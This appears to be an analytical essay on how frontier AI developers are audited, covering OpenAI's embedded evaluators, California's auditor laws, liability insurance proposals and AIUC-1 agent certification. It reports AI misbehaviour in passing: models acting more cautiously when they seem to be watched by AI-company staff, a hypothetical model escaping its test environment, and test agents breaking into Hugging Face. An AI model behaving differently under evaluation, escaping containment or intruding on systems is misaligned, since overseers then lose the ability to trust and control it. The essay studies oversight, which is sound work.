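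OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had confirmed that the three fired researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects the statements and sides largely with the researchers.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because neither side has published the disputed messages. The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. Anyone now assigned to help an evaluator knows that a person with that job was dismissed, and may find it safest to volunteer nothing. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak. He is not a neutral witness, but a confidential survey like the one Boeing ran among its delegated engineers in 2016 could check his account.

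### OpenAI's four contracts

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators:

| Evaluator | Its work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts | Narrower than METR had proposed, and a second study depends on further agreement |
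| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

This is less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in an interview for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, and a worried engineer is unlikely to want OpenAI told. Anthropic's management, by contrast, encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

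Apollo's publication terms are partly reassuring. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Employees' statements are harder to use. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

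In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. This is the most serious gap, because OpenAI will have four specialised studies but no audit of the company. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. METR can also set its own priorities within the training run it has been given.

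If Apollo began when OpenAI announced the contracts, its four months will end around March 2027. So as of early December 2026, METR's November reports on Anthropic were the fullest published results from this kind of access.

### Money and access

METR has reportedly secured $71 million in funding commitments. That is less than the $110 million that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations spends in a year on American reactors, whose designs change far more slowly than AI systems. Donations fund METR, and AI companies also give it model access and tokens.

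METR earns no fees from developers, but it could do much less of its work if they stopped giving it access. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". The remark is second-hand, but the pressure it describes is obvious. METR has said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, which suggests that it can resist some of this pressure.

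Other evaluators also have money at stake. Goodfire's case is especially awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have refused, which is evidence of its independence, but it may still hope to sell something to a client that valued it so highly.

Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of letting the audited company pay its auditor and to the alternatives, which they want the field to explore urgently. They also recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard terms prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving from an auditor to a developer or the reverse. OpenAI's rules for its new evaluators include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

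Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes paying evaluators from a shared pool funded by companies and governments, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The pool resembles the central fund in Gujarat, but plants there also had to admit whichever auditor they were assigned. A developer that pays into a pool but still chooses which evaluators get access keeps most of its influence, so the pool would help Accenture's independence more than METR's.

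### Changing models and no agreed pass mark

A ship's steel corrodes slowly enough for a surveyor to come back after a year, but Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Even a current estimate depends on which models the evaluator has seen. Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included the company's newer, unreleased models.

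A model may also behave differently during a test. In August 2026 Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small, but when the user seemed to work for an AI company, answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones do not. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that researchers in the field do not know how to solve the problem.

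The Federal Pacific breakers passed because the manufacturer apparently interfered with the tests. An AI model could pass a test misleadingly even if its developer and the evaluator were both honest. Chiodo's remedy is to sample a model's work when nothing suggests that anyone is watching. This would help catch problems that already occur in ordinary use, but Steinhardt objects that it does not let anyone anticipate new ones.

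Someone then has to decide what result is bad enough. TÜV SÜD's engineers at Brumadinho could compare their 1.09 with a recommended minimum of 1.3, but Anthropic writes its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. When the estimate is two and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3, people can honestly disagree about whether a company has passed a limit near two.

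Even if METR had agreed that Anthropic had crossed the line, it could not have stopped the company. An evaluator has no class to suspend, as a ship classification society does, and it pays no claim if it is wrong. It can publish its findings, but the developer, its investors or a government must decide whether to act.

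## Licensed auditors or insurers: two designs for checking AI developers

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws under which the state will register AI auditors and give some of them an official credential. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who doubts that buyers can keep AI testing honest, wants developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk would also pay for the harm.

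### California's official credential

Senate Bill 813 creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency decides who qualifies, under the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it would assess.

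An IVO may charge a company it assesses market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying more for a favorable result, but an auditor can still lose the whole fee if a harsh report leads the developer to hire someone else, as TÜV SÜD's staff feared Vale would do.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking account of misleading audit reports, poor records, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. These grounds are broad enough to cover a lenient auditor, but the agency would first have to discover the leniency. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding. The report need not include findings about any developer, so the agency may not learn from it what the IVO has passed.

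### Registration for everyone else

The companion law, AB 1405, applies to any firm that does a "covered" AI audit, which checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit in California without registering, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

An earlier California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Checking whether a developer does so would presumably be a covered audit. A research group that only measures what a model can do might not have to register, because a capability test does not check compliance.

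A law firm's commentary on Mondaq lists a registered auditor's main duties. The auditor may not review its own earlier work, and it may not take on an audit if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Its report must cover the scope of the audit, the results and the evidence for them, the remedies for any deficiencies, the limits of what the auditor examined, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor delivers the report to the company and keeps a copy for at least ten years.

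The rules on changing jobs became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The signed version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore give it a favorable report and apply as soon as the audit ends. The law keeps a narrower restriction on moves in the other direction. A firm cannot assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject matter at the client within the past 12 months.

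AB 1405 also forbids auditors from retaliating against employees who blow the whistle, and lets members of the public report misconduct through the registry. These provisions could matter more than the formal independence rules, because at Brumadinho the people best placed to expose the stability declaration were engineers inside the firm that signed it.

Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements because they already answer to a state board. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the new AI auditors with financial accounting firms. The comparison is apt but not entirely reassuring, because companies generally choose and pay their accountants too.

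On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that moved the agency's deadline for publishing its criteria for IVOs from January 2028, the date set by SB 813, to 1 May 2027. The agency must also complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Registration becomes compulsory thirteen months later.

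### What the legislature took out

Early drafts of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to seek certification, because a certificate would have protected them from some lawsuits over harm. The signed law does not include that protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The law firm on Mondaq takes this to mean that an audit may count in the company's favour. It could also count against the company. If an auditor warned in May that a model could escape its test environment, and the model escaped in July after the developer ignored the warning, the claimants would want to show the jury the report. A developer that expects bad findings may therefore prefer not to commission an audit, and the law allows that. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a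 press release from the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

The legislature also removed from the bill the state's power to decide what counts as passing. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), the June version would have created a seven-member commission, with seats for AI businesses, workers, academics and civil society. The commission would have published a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. The August amendments deleted the commission and both standards. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed these changes but still thought a state scheme for IVOs was premature.

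Each applicant now proposes its own tests, so two IVOs could examine the same model by different methods and a developer could choose the more lenient one. Classification societies faced a similar problem and adopted common minimum rules for the hulls of tankers and bulk carriers. Anthropic made a reasonable case for waiting in 2024, when it wrote that the right standards for AI were not yet obvious and that people would have to learn by trying some out. But the state will learn little from competing methods unless it can compare their results, which the law does not require IVOs to hand over.

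### The experts' advice to California

Newsom's order also convened four experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who has long worked on legal and regulatory design. Newsom presented the resulting 85-page plan in Washington on 18 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

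The plan would restore much of what the legislature had cut and add much more. The state would set baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing while training, developing and deploying their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

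CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want California to license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. They also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, as the regulator in Gujarat now does with pollution auditors. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

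Assignment is the most valuable of these ideas, but the experts only suggest considering it. The shortage of evaluators who understand frontier models would also be an obstacle.

Another suggestion is to add a surcharge to the fees companies pay auditors and spend it on CalCompute, a public computing service. This would be a mistake if audits stayed voluntary, because only companies that chose to be audited would pay it. The objection mostly disappears if audits are compulsory.

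The shutdown power would give audits some of the force that a classification society has when it suspends a ship's class. But the state, rather than the auditor, would hold the power, and could use it when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Newsom has changed his position on this. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down fully, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

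None of this is law. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and Newsom will soon leave office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", but that promise does not cover compulsory audits.

### Other plans for audits

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. Illinois goes further than California by requiring annual audits from 2028, while Connecticut has opted for a pilot.

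In June 2026, Anthropic published its own proposal, which the Assembly committee quotes at length. It would require developers of advanced systems to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, and compared this to aircraft regulation.

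The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by that January date. The accord carries no penalty for missing these dates, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026).

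| Arrangement | Must developers have an audit? | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | What can follow a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2026 laws | No | The developer | No automatic penalty, but a court may consider the audit |
| The California experts' advice | Yes | Developers pay, and the state might choose | The state could order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes, if they build advanced systems | The developer engages the evaluator | Government could block or reverse a release |
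| White House accord | Six companies have promised to hire an auditor | The developer | No penalty |

The arrangements also differ in who learns the result. Under AB 1405 the auditor reports to the developer, and under the accord a committee of the developer's board reviews compliance. Anthropic's proposal is the most open, because the evaluator would publish its review and could criticise how the developer behaved during it.

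The accord gives each company less than four weeks to find an auditor, so a company will probably turn to a firm it already knows. The deadline for hiring an auditor also falls a month before the deadline for the minimum internal controls, and an auditor may at first find few controls to check.

### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

An auditor may lose its client by being too strict, but it usually loses nothing by being too lenient. Weil's argument depends on insurers having a financial reason to avoid both mistakes. An insurer that demanded pointless precautions would lose customers to its rivals, and one that waived useful precautions would lose money on claims after accidents. Competition should therefore push insurers towards the precautions that are worth their cost.

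The insurance has to be compulsory because a developer may prefer to go without. If a start-up with $100 million causes $2 billion of harm, its victims can recover at most $100 million, and the start-up has no financial reason to worry about the other $1.9 billion. If the law required $2 billion of cover before release, the start-up would have to persuade insurers to take the risk and would pay for that risk through its premium before any accident happened. If no insurer accepted, the start-up could not release the model, which would give insurers more power than any AI evaluator has now.

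Insurers pay only what their customers legally owe, so the proposal depends on liability law. British boiler insurers had little reason to take workers' deaths into account, because few families could prove negligence. An AI insurer would likewise have little reason to consider harm that nobody could sue over. Weil therefore favours strict liability for some AI harms, under which the injured person would not have to prove that the developer was careless. California's attorney general is testing how far existing law applies by suing OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards.

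Weil accepts that insurance cannot fully deal with tail risks, because no policy would pay for the worst disasters. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed making developers pay for such risks in advance. When an AI system causes harm that a court can compensate, through a failure that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger.

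In simplified form, let p be the yearly chance of a small accident that does harm h, and q the yearly chance that the same carelessness causes an uninsurable disaster with harm H. The court would award

h + (q/p) × H.

Suppose the small accident has a 1 in 10 chance each year and does $20 million of harm, while the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would do $100 billion. The award is then $20 million plus one thousandth of $100 billion, or $120 million. On average, the developer would pay $12 million a year (0.1 × $120 million). This equals the expected annual harm, $2 million from small accidents plus $10 million from disasters.

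The idea works only if small accidents come first, because a developer whose first serious failure is the disaster would have paid nothing beforehand. A court would also have to estimate q and H, and experts disagree enormously about both. Some states, including California, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. In those states, the developer would pay the award, and the insurer would have no extra reason to inspect.

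### What insurers will cover now

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. State regulators have approved exclusions that let insurers drop harm caused by AI from ordinary business policies. With such an exclusion, a shop's general liability policy could pay if a customer slips on a wet floor but not if the shop's chatbot gives the customer dangerous advice.

Exclusions leave more people without compensation, but they may also help create the kind of insurance Weil wants. When an old policy covers AI by accident, the insurer has not priced the risk or asked how the customer controls it. A company that loses this cover has a reason to buy a policy written for AI, and the insurer selling that policy has an incentive to ask about the company's controls.

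These specialised policies typically pay no more than about $25 million to $50 million. California law counts an event as catastrophic if it could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which would pay for less than a third of a $1 billion loss.

The size of the policy also decides how much inspection an insurer will pay for. Suppose inspection cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 2% to 1%, again with invented figures:

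| The most the insurer would pay | What it saves on average each year by inspecting |
|---|---|
| $25 million | $250,000 |
| $50 million | $500,000 |
| $300 million | $3 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million |

METR has placed six people at Anthropic. If a team of that size cost $3 million a year, it would be well worth the money to society as a whole. But an insurer with $50 million at stake would lose $2.5 million a year by paying for it, and one with $300 million at stake would break even.

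Insurers usually split large risks, which further weakens each one's incentive to inspect. Ten insurers with $30 million each at stake would save only $300,000 apiece. Marine underwriters had the same problem when thirty of them shared a policy on one ship. Insurers could solve it by sharing the cost of one inspection, as American fire insurers did when they backed a common laboratory, but somebody would have to organise it.

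Weil's requirement would raise these amounts by law, and insurers might sell the extra cover if developers paid enough. But if legislators required $10 billion of cover and insurers would sell only $500 million, the law would in effect ban frontier development, and developers would press legislators to lower the figure or have the government supply the rest. A law can create far more cover than insurers will sell to one company, as it does in the American nuclear industry, where every reactor owner helps pay for an accident at another's reactor.

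### A certificate linked to a policy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, is trying to combine testing and insurance, as Hartford did for boilers. It has written a standard, AIUC-1, for AI agents that businesses use, such as customer service assistants. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

Before a company gets the certificate, an outside auditor examines its policies and controls, including who is responsible when the agent fails and what records the company keeps. Testers also attack the agent itself, for example by trying to make it reveal another customer's address, invent a refund policy, produce harmful advice or use a software tool without permission. The certificate lasts a year, but the testing recurs at least every three months because a change to the underlying model can invalidate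 earlier results.

The insurer then uses the test results to help decide whether to cover the agent and at what price. If an agent invents refunds in 5% of tests, for example, the insurer might refuse cover until the company fixes the problem, charge more, or exclude wrong refunds from the policy. Requiring a fix makes the agent safer, but the other two responses may protect only the insurer.

The Underwriting Company has a reason to keep its standard strict as long as it pays part of the claims. Young insurance businesses often place the risk with larger insurers and earn a commission on each policy. Such a firm gains immediately from selling more policies and suffers from bad ones only later, when the larger insurers will no longer tolerate the losses. The share of each loss that the company itself pays therefore matters when judging AIUC-1.

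AIUC-1 also deals with a different problem from the one that worries California's experts. It certifies products that run on frontier models, and mostly addresses losses a business could survive. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were part of OpenAI's own tests, so certifying a customer service assistant would not have stopped them.

### Cyber insurers and the questionnaire

Cyber insurance is the closest modern precedent, and it is discouraging. Insurers have often priced a company's risk from a questionnaire, sometimes adding an automated scan of its public websites, without sending anyone to inspect its systems.

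In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that multi-factor authentication had protected only the manufacturer's firewall and not its servers. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

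An engineer could have discovered this before the policy began. But an insurer that can cancel a policy over a false answer has less reason to check the answer beforehand, since it can check after a claim. Waiting saves the insurer money but does nothing to prevent the attack. Cancellation would be worse under compulsory liability insurance, because the people left unpaid would be strangers who had never seen the questionnaire. A law could protect them by making the insurer pay anyway and then recover the money from its dishonest customer, which would also give the insurer a reason to check before signing.

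Cyber insurers became stricter after ransomware claims rose around 2020, and many began to require protections such as multi-factor authentication. So an insurer's losses can improve its customers' behaviour, as Weil expects. But the insurers acted only after a wave of losses, and waiting for losses is acceptable when the harm is stolen data but much less so when it is fifty deaths.

### Too little data, and too many customers with the same model

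Insurers normally set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has few. Suppose insurers watch six developers for three years and see no catastrophic loss. The probability of this would be 83% if each developer had a 1% yearly chance of such a loss (0.99¹⁸), and 40% if the yearly chance were 5% (0.95¹⁸). Three years without a loss would therefore hardly help an insurer tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk, and by then the developers would be selling quite different models.

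Trout, who favours insurers as regulators, replies that insurers have to study the causes of rare losses instead of waiting for claims. Studying near misses would help. California's experts want companies to report more kinds of critical safety incidents, and to do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days. If insurers could see these reports, they might learn from escapes that did little damage before anyone had to pay for a very damaging one. This is a good reply for failures that give some warning.

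The more serious difficulty is that thousands of businesses may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to $25 million, and each customer has a 1% yearly chance of a full loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $250 million. If all the customers use one model and a single fault causes all their losses at once, the average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $25 billion in one year out of a hundred. It would need enormous reserves to survive that year.

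Software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. Spreading policies across industries and countries would have given an insurer little protection.

Insurers can respond by limiting how many businesses using the same model they cover, buying reinsurance or excluding failures that hit many customers at once. An exclusion keeps the insurer solvent but leaves others to bear the loss. A limit for each model is better because the insurer would have to find out which model each customer uses and how it might fail. But the insurer would still be dealing with the businesses that use the model, when only the developer can repair it.

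### Would licensed auditors be any stricter?

Insurers can also compete by being lenient, as boiler insurers did when they sold cheap policies and rarely looked inside the boilers. But a lenient insurer has to pay for some of the losses it fails to prevent, while a lenient licensed auditor is penalised only if the state notices its mistakes and takes away its licence.

The threat of losing its licence deters an auditor more when it has more clients. Suppose every client pays the same fee and would leave after a harsh report, and an auditor that lost its licence would lose them all. An auditor with 100 clients would risk 100 fees to keep one, so a 1% chance of exposure is enough to make a false pass unprofitable, but with four clients the chance has to be 25%. Underwriters Laboratories had enough clients to risk losing a maker of electric irons, but there are only a handful of frontier developers,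 and a specialised auditor may depend on two or three of them.

The state can improve these odds by repeating some of the audits to catch more false passes, or by assigning the auditors so that they don't lose clients for writing harsh reports. Both measures were part of the package that worked in Gujarat. SB 813 requires neither, and as long as developers may refuse an audit altogether, an IVO known for being strict could keep its licence but have nobody to audit.
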